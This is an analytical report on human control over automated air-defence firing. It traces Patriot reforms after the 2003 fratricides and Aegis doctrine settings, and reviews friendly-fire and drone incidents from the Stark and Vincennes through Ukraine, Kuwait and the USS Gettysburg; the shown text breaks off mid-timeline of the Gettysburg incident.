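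The Board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with crews fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. More missiles would be a reason to let the computer fire, but with aircraft among them there would also be reason to have a person check. The Board did not publicly resolve this conflict, but its wording leaves room for a compromise in which the machine handles most steps and a person controls the few that matter most.

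The Army changed the software first. It developed post-deployment build 6 (PDB-6), a new software version for a weapon already in service, to correct many of the deficiencies that had surfaced in Iraq. The Army was still working on the same problems in later versions. The improvements listed for PDB-8 in 2016 included better identification of aircraft, measures against false tracks and better use of Mode 5, the successor to the IFF mode that had performed so badly in 2003. In ground tests, mostly with simulated targets, Patriot did not always classify objects correctly. The new IFF software sent out too many queries and appeared to work less well than the previous version. The Army corrected the IFF software, and after a final test that ended in November 2017, DOT&E judged PDB-8 comparable to or better than PDB-7.

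Some tests that would have shown whether the errors of 2003 could recur happened very late or not at all. DOT&E's 2005 entry, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, recommended testing Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, where even a tiny error rate can kill friendly pilots. The recommendation was still open in 2016. The office also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, which is what the software had mistaken the Tornado for. The Army postponed that test to 2021 because it had no suitable target.

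For the longer term, the Board looked to the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a joint project with European firms that was to absorb Patriot by about 2015. A MEADS battery would have had three radars, all-round coverage and close connections to other air defence systems, which the Board expected to give crews a much better picture of the sky. The Pentagon decided not to field MEADS and ended its part in the development in 2013. Patriot remained in service.

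### The trigger stays in the van

A Patriot crew fights from the Engagement Control Station, a van at the battery. After 2003 the Army considered moving the firing decision from the van to a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, where more people could look at more information. The Center would be similar to the combat information center on a Navy cruiser. Hawley's 2007 review describes a trial of the Center, part of the operational test of PDB-6. If the trial succeeded, the Center would become the "trigger-puller" for Patriot units. Hawley took the proposal as an implicit admission that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements.

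For the proposal to work, the Center had to give its staff a picture good enough to improve their decisions, and do so in time. These requirements conflicted because each additional person who looks at a track uses some of the few seconds available.

Hawley's 2007 review lists the Center among the changes "in the offing". Ten years later, the crew in the van apparently still made the firing decision. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a crew of a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator. The officer typically decides whether to fire, with support from the assistant. Hawley writes that by 2017 the Army had modified the chain of command to provide additional oversight of firing decisions, but he does not explain how. The most likely reading is that headquarters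 watched the van more closely and could forbid a shot, while the officer inside still decided whether to fire when headquarters allowed it.

### Training reform

Much of this change in training was lost as it passed through a school, many separate units and the Army's personnel system, whereas a software change reaches every battery that installs it.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory wanted to replace the rote drills that the Army's inquiry had criticised. It proposed deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on cases chosen to stretch them, with expert coaching and detailed feedback. The team and the air defence school built a demonstration from stand-alone simulators and sample lessons, with experienced soldiers as instructors, and tried it on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The results were positive on all of the team's criteria.

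By 2011 Army units could acquire the simulators, but the Army had done little to restructure the training itself, although the team thought restructuring was the most important part. Staff at the facility that gave crews their advanced training told the team that many crews arrived needing remedial lessons first.

In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) warned that adding events like the 2003 shootdowns to training scenarios would not be enough, because the next war would bring different surprises. They wanted crews who expected the system to be right most of the time and could recognise when it was not. By 2017 the Army had added such incidents to its courses, but Hawley describes most of the changes as add-ons to the old curriculum and writes that the Army had not implemented the new approaches. He still credits the Army with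 what he calls perhaps the most important change, accepting that the system is not always right.

Staffing changed least. Research that Hawley cites suggests that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become merely competent at a job this complex. But people moved between units because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and routine personnel practices. Hawley made this complaint in 2011 and again in 2017.

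### The same finding in four tests

DOT&E's summaries are a useful check on Hawley's assessment, because he had a stake in the reforms he was judging. The summaries' wording hardly changed from one software version to the next.

| Version tested | When | Finding on training |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | After preparation that ran to summer 2006 | Inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements |
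| PDB-6.5 | Between the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-7 | The same |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | The same, made worse by the loss of experienced operators |
| PDB-8 | September 2016 to November 2017 | "Long-standing shortfalls" continued |

The 2016 summary repeats the finding on PDB-7, so it adds no new evidence, but it shows that the recommendation to improve training was still open three years later. Hawley's team helped evaluate the PDB-6 test, so that result is not fully independent of him. The later results are better corroboration. In its 2018 summary, DOT&E still recorded the shortfall, but its only recommendation concerned new problems in how operators and the system worked together.

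DOT&E does not publicly define a "complex" engagement. In fiscal year 2013, Patriot intercepted four short-range ballistic missiles and three cruise missiles in five flight tests, so crews and equipment could hit a target once they had one, and the problem probably lay elsewhere. The tests did not measure whether a crew would notice something odd after hours of quiet. DOT&E asked the Army to launch targets unannounced within longer time windows, and that request was also open in both 2013 and 2016.

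The PDB-7 test finding is harder to interpret because the Army had moved many of the unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy, leaving many novices and a wide spread of ability. A more settled unit would probably have done better. But the transfers were also an example of the staffing problem Hawley had been describing, which could affect a battery in a real war as well.

Hawley saw the problems in the PDB-6 trial firsthand. Before the test, the unit completed its scheduled training events but missed its performance targets. During the test, fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. The organisers rewrote parts of the script to work around the crews' weaknesses. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard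 prepared them for, but the request to release it contained the usual assurance that "all is well with the system" and mostly left out the problems with crews.

Hawley found a procedural reason why test findings about poor training were not acted on. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, Army rules oblige the programme manager to produce a "get well" plan with a deadline, and an independent evaluator monitors the manager's progress. Other commands were responsible for training, and the evaluator judged that he had no authority to give them tasks. He could tell them about a weakness, but they did not have to answer or produce a plan.

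### Did the Army forget?

The table groups the changes by their status at two dates. Most of it is based on Hawley's accounts, and the later column uses Graves and colleagues and DOT&E.

| Change | By 2011 | By 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force holds engagement authority | Not reported | In place |
| Weapon Safe | Adopted | Not reported |
| Firing decision moves to a battalion centre | Tried; outcome not reported | Apparently dropped |
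| Software fixes for identification and false tracks | Begun | Still under way |
| Stand-alone training equipment | Adopted | Adopted, with a new trainer added |
| Training on incidents like those of 2003 | Not reported | Adopted as an addition to old courses |
| Deliberate practice | Demonstrated, then little follow-up | Not implemented |
| Longer service in crew jobs | Not adopted | Not adopted |

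Fourteen years after the war, Graves and colleagues still called the fratricides "the most demonstrative and salient indicator of the training problem" and built a new training tool in response. They interviewed expert air defenders, identified the events that force a crew to make a decision, and turned those events into computer exercises about a fictional air defence mission in the south-eastern United States. Soldiers who tried the tool at Fort Bragg reported improvement in 11 skills, though only six of the gains were statistically significant. Because the soldiers rated themselves, the results do not show that crews would have made better decisions in combat. The researchers gave copies to the air defence school and several units to supplement existing instruction.

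They also found that most air defenders' training still emphasized technical knowledge of their system at the expense of decision-making. People inside the Army remembered the accident and could explain its causes, but most crews' training had changed much less than was needed to address them.

The command rule and the software held up better, mostly because they did not rely on anyone's memory. A battery follows its rules of engagement even if its newest lieutenant has never heard of Nathan White, and Weapon Safe, when it is on, requires consent even with a novice at the console. Better judgement has to be taught again to every new crew, and Patriot crews changed often. Weapon Safe still depends on that training, because a poorly trained operator may approve the same mistaken shot after a short delay.

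However, the evidence that the limits lasted is uneven. Hawley's statement that restrictions were still in place in 2017 concerned the Air Force's authority, not Weapon Safe. American Patriots also faced nothing like a saturation attack in the years the statement covered, so the rule lasted under fairly light pressure.

There is little public evidence on crews after 2018. DOT&E's 2020 summary contains no finding on training or operator control. It reports that the pandemic had pushed the next operational test from June 2021 to March 2022.

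### IBCS

The larger change since then is the Army's move of its air and missile defence units to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network through which any connected radar can supply data to any connected weapon. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which has worked on the programme since 2004, reports that the Army approved full-rate production in April 2023 and that IBCS will eventually replace the Army's older air defence command systems (GTRI, 2025).

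IBCS could give Patriot crews much of what the Defense Science Board had hoped to get from MEADS. In a test in November 2015, a Patriot interceptor hit a low-flying cruise missile using data from a different kind of radar, a Sentinel, relayed through the new network's operations centre. Confirmation from a different kind of radar would be much stronger evidence than the matching reports of 2003, which came from two radars of the same kind. A battery cut off from its battalion might also be less isolated. But a shared picture can also spread errors. If the network labels a friendly jet as a missile, every connected battery may see the same wrong label, and their agreement would be little evidence that the label is correct.

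A network also makes it harder to establish who controls a shot. When one centre can draw on several radars and batteries, the person who consents to a shot need not be at the battery that fires it. In 2007 Hawley listed a future integrated command system among the new concepts for giving operators effective control, but ten years later he wrote that he saw in Patriot's successors the same habit of fielding systems with unresolved problems. Neither GTRI nor DOT&E's account of the 2015 test covers who holds engagement authority under IBCS, or whether the network includes a consent step like Weapon Safe.

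## Air defence under mass missile and drone attack, 2022 to 2026

The limits American commanders placed on Patriot after 2003 lasted through years when American batteries faced few missiles. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, exposed air defence crews to much heavier attack. Most of the crews whose actions became public were not American. Ukraine and Kuwait operate their batteries and fighters under their own rules, and neither is known to have adopted the American limits.

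### Patriot in automatic mode, May 2023

Ukraine received its first Patriots in the spring of 2023. At about 03:30 on 16 May, Russia attacked with 25 missiles from the north, south and east, and it also sent attack drones that night. Russia claimed to have destroyed a Patriot with a Kinzhal air-launched ballistic missile. Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat sought to reassure viewers on national television. Ukrinform's *Patriot system cannot be destroyed by Kinzhal single missile* (2023) quotes him as saying that automatic mode lets Patriot shoot down targets "without human intervention, as it did last night".

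Ihnat's remark matters because armed forces rarely admit in public that a Patriot fired automatically in combat, but he was giving a short explanation to a worried audience. He listed manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, whereas Hawley describes only the last two for firing. In the English translation, "as it did last night" more naturally means that the system fired automatically, though it could mean only that it shot targets down. Even if it did fire automatically, the crew may have been watching and able to stop a shot, and may not have intervened because they agreed with every engagement.

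The Ukrainian news site Babel relays an account by Colonel Serhiy Yaremenko, who commanded the 96th anti-aircraft missile brigade. It seems to concern the same night, since he places it in the massive attack that followed Ukraine's first Kinzhal interception on 4 May. He said sixteen ballistic targets arrived at almost the same time from different directions, most of them aimed at the Patriot. The crews divided the targets by sector and destroyed them at minimum range, but high enough to limit damage on the ground.

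Yaremenko describes a larger human role than Ihnat does, but both accounts can be true. Crews can divide up the sky and choose which kinds of threat the computer may engage, then let it fire. One crew may also have used automatic mode while another approved its own shots. Neither man gave the settings for any particular engagement, and their emphasis differed because Ihnat was defending a machine's reputation and Yaremenko was praising his soldiers.

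A crew would want automatic fire in a mass attack because there are so many targets. Even at five seconds per approval, one operator would need 80 seconds to approve fire on sixteen targets, and two crews with eight targets each would need 40 seconds. In five seconds, an operator can do little more than accept what the display shows.

The risk to friendly aircraft was also probably much lower than in Iraq. If 20 Ukrainian aircraft (an invented number) had been flying on 16 May, the 2003 error rate would give about 0.001 expected wrong engagements, compared with 16 real targets. The true rate would be higher for jets close to a battery during a raid, but even a rate 100 times higher would mean only about a one in ten chance of a mistake. Automatic fire could therefore have been a sensible choice that night.

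It did not give complete protection. Ukraine's air force claimed to have shot down all 25 missiles, but Babel reports that a Russian missile damaged the Patriot, which returned to service within days. Yaremenko also said that his crews had trained against ballistic missiles only in simulation, and that even the simulated results were below 100 per cent.

None of this shows how Ukrainian crews normally operate. Yaremenko credited Patriot with more than 80 targets in a month, so the 16 ballistic targets were less than a fifth. Ihnat spoke about only one night and did not say who ordered automatic mode, how long it stayed on, or whether it covered aircraft as well as missiles.

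### The F-16 lost in August 2024

Automatic fire becomes more dangerous when a country's fighters chase the same cruise missiles that its ground batteries are targeting, because the pilots have to fly close to them. Ukraine took on this risk in August 2024, when it started using newly delivered American-designed F-16 fighters against Russian missiles and drones.

On 26 August 2024, during a Russian attack with more than 200 missiles and drones, an F-16 crashed and killed its pilot, Oleksii Mes. Ukraine's General Staff confirmed the loss three days later and said it had lost contact with the aircraft as it approached its next target. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, then claimed that a Patriot had shot it down because units had failed to coordinate. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, criticised her for the claim and said an investigation was under way. American officials quoted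 in the press also raised the possibility of pilot error.

The crash and the pilot's death are certain. The Patriot claim rests on what Bezuhla said she had learned, and she offered no evidence that outsiders could check. Even if she was right, the battery's mode would still be unknown. The crew might have approved a shot at a misidentified jet, or the software might have fired without approval. An interceptor aimed at a real missile might also have switched to the jet on its final approach, much as Hawley believes happened to Nathan White in 2003. A consent step would help against unapproved firing and perhaps against misidentification, but not against an interceptor switching targets, because the operator would have approved a correct target.

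President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Oleshchuk on 30 August without publicly blaming him for the crash. The dismissal changed the air force's commander but not the authority of Patriot crews and their computers, so it was not a rollback. Ukraine announced no new restriction on Patriot at the time. It may have changed flight corridors or firing rules secretly, since it had good reason not to tell Russia when its batteries would hold fire.

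### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which were then under attack from Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and said an investigation into the cause had begun (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

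CENTCOM did not specify whether "air defenses" meant missile batteries or fighter aircraft. Kuwait has Patriots, and early rumours blamed a ground-based system of that kind, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026).

A different explanation emerged within a day. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles and hit all three jets. The Journal cited three people familiar with the initial findings. Sources for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also no longer considered ground fire the leading theory.

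The physical evidence supports the same explanation. Footage showed one F-15E spinning down with its engines burning and its vertical tails gone. Rogoway judged that heavy surface-to-air missiles usually do worse damage, and that three shootdowns with no deaths suggested small warheads striking from behind, though he did not rule out a ground-based missile. A former Air Force fighter pilot reached much the same conclusion in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A video that appeared on 6 March seems to show an F/A-18 and an F-15E close together in one frame. Nobody has authenticated it, but TWZ considers it probably genuine.

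If the F/A-18 was responsible, a person fired each missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that the pilot selects a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile, and the radar locks onto a target almost immediately. The aircraft then displays a cue to shoot, and the missile launches when the pilot presses the trigger. The former pilot said he could imagine one accidental launch, but not three.

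Machines may still have contributed earlier in the engagement. The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, also relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that radars picked up the American jets and assessed them as a threat before the pilot opened fire. Investigators were checking whether the jets' identification signals worked, whether Kuwait knew their planned routes, and whether the two sides could communicate through the jamming. The former F/A-18 pilot wondered whether a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft and the Kuwaiti had then "seen what he wanted to see", but found even that hard to believe. People can make such mistakes at close range without software being involved. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after misidentifying them by eye, killing 26 people.

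Some commentators still drew lessons from the first explanation. On 5 March, two days after the Wall Street Journal's report, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the losses to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. The article mentions the F/A-18 report but claims that "the general consensus" pointed to a Patriot. It also concedes that the public might never learn whether software or a person was at fault, and that an F-15 looks quite different on a sensor from the ballistic missiles Patriot was there to stop. Those were good reasons to doubt the Patriot theory, but the headline still presented the incident as a warning about AI.

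New Lines Magazine recalled the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and anyone who knew about them would understandably have suspected Patriot first. But mistakenly blaming Patriot leads to the wrong remedy, because a Weapon Safe switch in every Kuwaiti battery would not have stopped a pilot who pressed the trigger three times.

The early account has also persisted. Laird's undated opinion article *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* describes Kuwaiti air defence operators who misread a cluttered radar picture and "followed their procedures correctly". It doesn't mention the F/A-18, and no published finding supports its claim about procedures. Laird's larger argument is that each country in the coalition was fighting from its own radar picture, which makes misidentification likely. That argument applies to both accounts, because a controller guiding a fighter needs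 to know where friendly aircraft are as much as a Patriot crew does.

The F/A-18 explanation isn't an official finding either. In June, *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still said the claim that one Kuwaiti jet made all three shots was uncorroborated. It was reporting an Iranian state television interview in which three pilots said their low-level raid on Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait, had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the Americans. The pilots had an obvious interest in claiming credit. They also said the raid took place on the second day of the war, 1 March, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third day. The pilots may have been counting loosely. CENTCOM did confirm that Iranian aircraft were among the attackers.

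No official explanation appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, says only that friendly fire destroyed the three jets, citing CENTCOM. The Pentagon Inspector General's September report assessed equipment losses between April and June, after the incident. The main question is therefore why the Kuwaiti pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing, which The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) raised in June.

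Kuwait's military said that "joint technical measures were taken" after the shootdown, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but gave no details. The measures could be new identification codes, agreed flight routes or a restriction on who may fire. Only the restriction would be a rollback, and only if it took a decision away from a machine. The magazine counts this as the second time in 15 months that friendly fire brought down American fighters in the Middle East, after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet in December 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) links the Gettysburg accident to rushed training and failed equipment.

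### Drones that nobody fired at

On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. The next day two American officials, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a preliminary explanation. They said that the enemy drone came in low while an American drone was returning to the base, and that the defenders may have confused the two and so did not try to shoot the attacker down (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

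On this account, the defenders held fire because they mistook an enemy for a friend, and people died. That would be the opposite of the error that killed the Tornado's crew in 2003. But unnamed officials gave this account only a day after the attack, so it deserves the same wariness as the first reports from Kuwait. The defenders could have failed to fire for other reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

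On 1 March 2026, the day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The soldiers had been in bunkers since seven in the morning. At about 09:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear and they took off their protective gear. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof of the command post. The Army's report, which the Associated Press obtained in December, found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm sounded before it hit, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army was judging its own conduct, and some soldiers' sworn statements conflict with its conclusion that it had made "every effort" to protect them. If it is right that nothing detected the drone, the drone did not get through because someone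 decided to hold fire.

The table compares these attacks with the one on Ukraine's Patriots.

| Problem for the defenders | Case | Would automatic fire have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing detected the drone | Port Shuaiba, 2026 | No, because there was no track to fire at |
| Defenders took the drone for their own | Tower 22, 2024, on the early account | Only if the software had identified it correctly |
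| Too many missiles to approve one by one | Ukraine, May 2023 | Probably |

Automating more of the firing helps most when the system has already detected and correctly identified its targets and the crew has too little time to act. It doesn't repair a radar or help a crew distinguish its own drones from the enemy's. A commander who responded to Tower 22 by allowing more automatic firing might only have put returning American drones at risk.

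Failing to stop one attack can also make defenders quicker to fire at the next aircraft. Aktuálně.cz reports that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after the strike on Port Shuaiba. The alert may help explain the shots at the F-15Es the next morning, though no investigator has publicly made the connection.

### What is known about a return to automatic mode

Evidence that war undid a rollback would have to come from a force that restricted automatic fire and then relaxed the restriction under attack. Ukraine doesn't meet the first condition, since its crews were new to Patriot and there is no public sign that they began with anything like the American rules of 2003. Ihnat's remark is good evidence that a force under mass attack will use automatic mode, but not that anyone had to give up an earlier safeguard to do so.

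American Patriot units would be the better test because they had Weapon Safe and an Air Force commander over them, and American forces faced Iranian ballistic missiles in 2026. But public accounts of that war don't establish which mode the crews used, whether they switched Weapon Safe off, or how far the Air Force delegated its authority. The shootdown over Kuwait doesn't answer these questions, since the leading explanation involves a Kuwaiti pilot.

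Mass attacks also create pressure against automatic fire. Laird argues that coalition forces in 2026 used up interceptors faster than industry could replace them, partly because batteries that could not share their tracks fired at the same targets. If two batteries each fire two interceptors at the same 16 missiles, they use 64 interceptors, but 32 would be enough if they divided the targets. Automatic mode can make this waste worse unless the batteries are linked or divide the targets by sector, as Yaremenko's crews did. A force that is short of interceptors therefore has a reason to keep a person in the decision to fire, especially against cheap drones that slower or less expensive weapons could handle.

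Crews may well let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles during the worst minutes of a raid and require operator consent for everything else. Patriot apparently allowed this combination in 2003, and the Ukrainian accounts are consistent with it. Only a record of the batteries' settings could confirm that crews work this way, and Ukraine has little reason to publish one while Russia could use it to plan the next raid.

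## Aegis and the Navy, from the Stark and the Vincennes to the Gettysburg

The US Navy's cruisers and destroyers use Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles and can carry an engagement from detection to launch. It entered service in 1983. The crew runs it from the combat information center, a windowless room full of displays. Aegis gives a captain much finer control than Patriot does over what the computer may shoot at. The Navy has still shot down an airliner and one of its own jets with Aegis, and in both cases a person gave the order.

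### Settings and pre-written rules

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four settings in *Army of None* (2018).

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Choose the target and order the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out how to hit the target | Order the shot |
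| Auto SM | Also runs more of the steps between decision and launch | Still take a deliberate action before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that fits an active rule | Nothing, unless they want to stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM counts as semi-automatic, and only Auto-Special is fully automatic. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air defence weapon.

Aegis stands out for its rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Officers write them in advance, the captain approves them, and the crew switches each one on or off as the situation changes. A rule can specify a track's speed, height, range, direction and IFF reply. For example, a captain could activate a hypothetical rule in Auto-Special to fire at any track that is within 15 nautical miles, below 1,000 feet, faster than 450 knots and not giving a friendly IFF reply.

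| Track, with no friendly IFF reply | Does the ship fire? |
|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile at 50 feet and 550 knots | Yes |
| Airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots | No: too high and too slow |
| Friendly jet coming in to land at 2,000 feet and 300 knots | No: too high and too slow |
| Attack drone at 500 feet and 100 knots | No: too slow, so the crew has to deal with it |

The rule protects the two aircraft even when IFF fails, but it also makes the system ignore the drone. The captain could write another rule for drones, or leave them to the crew.

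Hawley found Patriot's automatic mode nearly all-or-nothing, but an Aegis captain can let the computer engage one narrow kind of target and keep control of the rest. The captain decides this hours before the attack, with time to think and consult, though that helps only if the attack resembles the one the captain had in mind. A rollback can be equally small, since switching off a single rule returns one kind of target to the crew without anyone outside the ship having to know.

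### The Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The Stark was not an Aegis ship, but it carried a Phalanx, an automatic gun meant to shoot down missiles seconds before they strike.

The Stark's crew had known about the Iraqi aircraft well before it fired. Iraq regularly attacked tankers trading with Iran, and American crews had grown used to its aircraft flying past. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, found that the crew sent its first radio warning at about the time the pilot launched. The Phalanx was in standby, the decoy launchers were not ready until seconds before impact, and the ship had not turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. It was a lookout who saw the missiles coming.

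A Phalanx in automatic mode might have hit one of the missiles fired at the Stark if the ship's superstructure had not blocked its line of sight. But leaving it in that mode for weeks, in waters full of neutral traffic and friendly aircraft, would also have been risky. The captain had other options that didn't require giving a machine authority to fire, such as warning the pilot earlier and turning the ship.

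Sharp's investigators concluded that the rules of engagement had already allowed the Stark to defend itself. The Navy relieved Captain Glenn Brindel of command, and both he and the officer directing the ship's weapons left the service with reprimands. The Pentagon then revised the rules to stress that a captain did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The change made sense after the Stark, but it encouraged captains to fire earlier. Fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the captain of the Vincennes fired without waiting to be attacked and shot down an Iranian airliner.

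### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared that belief with the data Aegis had recorded.

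| | What the crew believed or reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily, at about 12,000 feet when the missiles left |
| Speed | Increasing as it came closer | About 380 knots, normal for an airliner |
| IFF | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a civilian code |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. Fogarty's investigators thought that the operator had left his IFF query pointed at the airport after the Airbus took off, and so picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there. The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. An operator had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Later analysts have suggested that software may have contributed.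 Aegis had merged the track with one from another ship and changed its number, and the old number was reassigned to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data for that other aircraft.

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. He told his superior that he intended to engage, held off as the aircraft came closer, and authorised the shot at about ten miles. He had roughly four minutes to judge the aircraft while still fighting the gunboats. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and decided that it was no threat.

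Fogarty's report attributes much of the error to stress, fixation on one task and unconscious distortion of data. Once one officer had announced an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit. The reports the crew shouted to Rogers were less accurate than the data on their screens, and in the report's opinion he might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

Auto-Special would not have shot down the Airbus under a rule written for sea-skimming missiles, like the invented one above, because the aircraft was far too high and too slow. It might have done so under a loosely written rule against aircraft. The Vincennes case is therefore weak evidence for automatic fire in general, but it does show that a person in charge of the shot can be the weakest part of the system.

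### What the Navy changed after 1988

Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the air defence, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci decided against it. Nobody lost a command. The official explanation still rested on human error, and most of the remedies followed from that. Fogarty wanted altitude shown on the large screens, better training for crews in confused, low-level conflicts, and closer coordination with civilian air traffic control.

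Congress also heard from psychologists, and in 1990 the Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers put experienced officers through simulated encounters with ambiguous aircraft and studied how they made decisions. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected the results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998). The officers seldom compared several explanations. They mostly recognised a familiar pattern and acted on it, which is fast and usually right but makes a wrong first impression hard to correct.

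TADMUS produced a prototype display and a form of team training. The display plotted a track's height and speed over time, which would show that an airliner was climbing, and set out the evidence for and against each explanation of the track. In the training, crews practised passing on information before anyone asked for it and correcting each other's mistakes. Teams that had this training performed better in simulator trials than teams that had not. These results don't prove that a crew would do better in combat, but the work directly addresses the failure on the Vincennes, where the right information was in the room but did not reach the captain in a usable form.

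The Navy did not publicly withdraw any automated authority after the Stark or Vincennes disasters, and Aegis kept Auto-Special. There was no obvious authority to withdraw, because the Stark's crew had left its automatic gun off and the captain of the Vincennes gave the order to fire.

### The Gettysburg before the shot

Early on 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Nobody died. The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later. In a summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the strike group. Forceful backup means speaking up loudly enough when a colleague is making a mistake, which TADMUS had tried to train crews to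 do.

The Gettysburg helped escort the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, and its captain was in charge of missile defence for the whole group, while officers on the carrier controlled the fighters. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, considers this split a small but crucial weakness, because the ship that fired the missiles depended on the carrier to know where friendly aircraft were.

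The two ships had spent little time working together. In the 45 days before the accident, the Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy had cut a ten-day exercise before the deployment to two days because it was short of tankers to refuel the ships. The cruiser also did not help plan the group's first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. According to Shukla, its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and missiles were to hand over targets.

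The cruiser's equipment was in poor condition too. Three systems should have told the crew which aircraft were friendly:

- IFF in its newest encrypted form, Mode 5. The watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in the week before the accident.
- Link 16, a data network on which each friendly aircraft reports its own position and identity.
- Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which merges radar data from several ships and aircraft into one picture.

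Link 16 performance had been visibly worse for weeks. Shukla lists CEC among the systems with known faults before the deployment. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in a magazine essay that CEC was down that night. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* reproduces the essay. Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources, so his details need more caution than the Navy's.

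### Two missiles in a minute

The group launched its strikes on the evening of 21 December, and the Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. A US official told TWZ at the time that the ships and aircraft shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. By the time the last American aircraft were returning, the Gettysburg's crew had spent hours looking for and finding cruise missiles.

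The times below are Zulu, the military's name for universal time, which is three hours behind Yemen. The accounts differ by about a minute.

1. From about 18:15 until just after 21:00, the Gettysburg loses Link 16.
2. In the five hours before the shot, IFF fails and the crew resets it five times. Nobody reports this to the strike group, although the group's standing orders require working IFF.
3. Late in the evening a helicopter lands on the cruiser, and the crew reduces the coverage of the main radar to protect it. The radar on an E-2D, the carrier's airborne early warning aircraft, is also faulty. The watch in the combat information center changes around this time.
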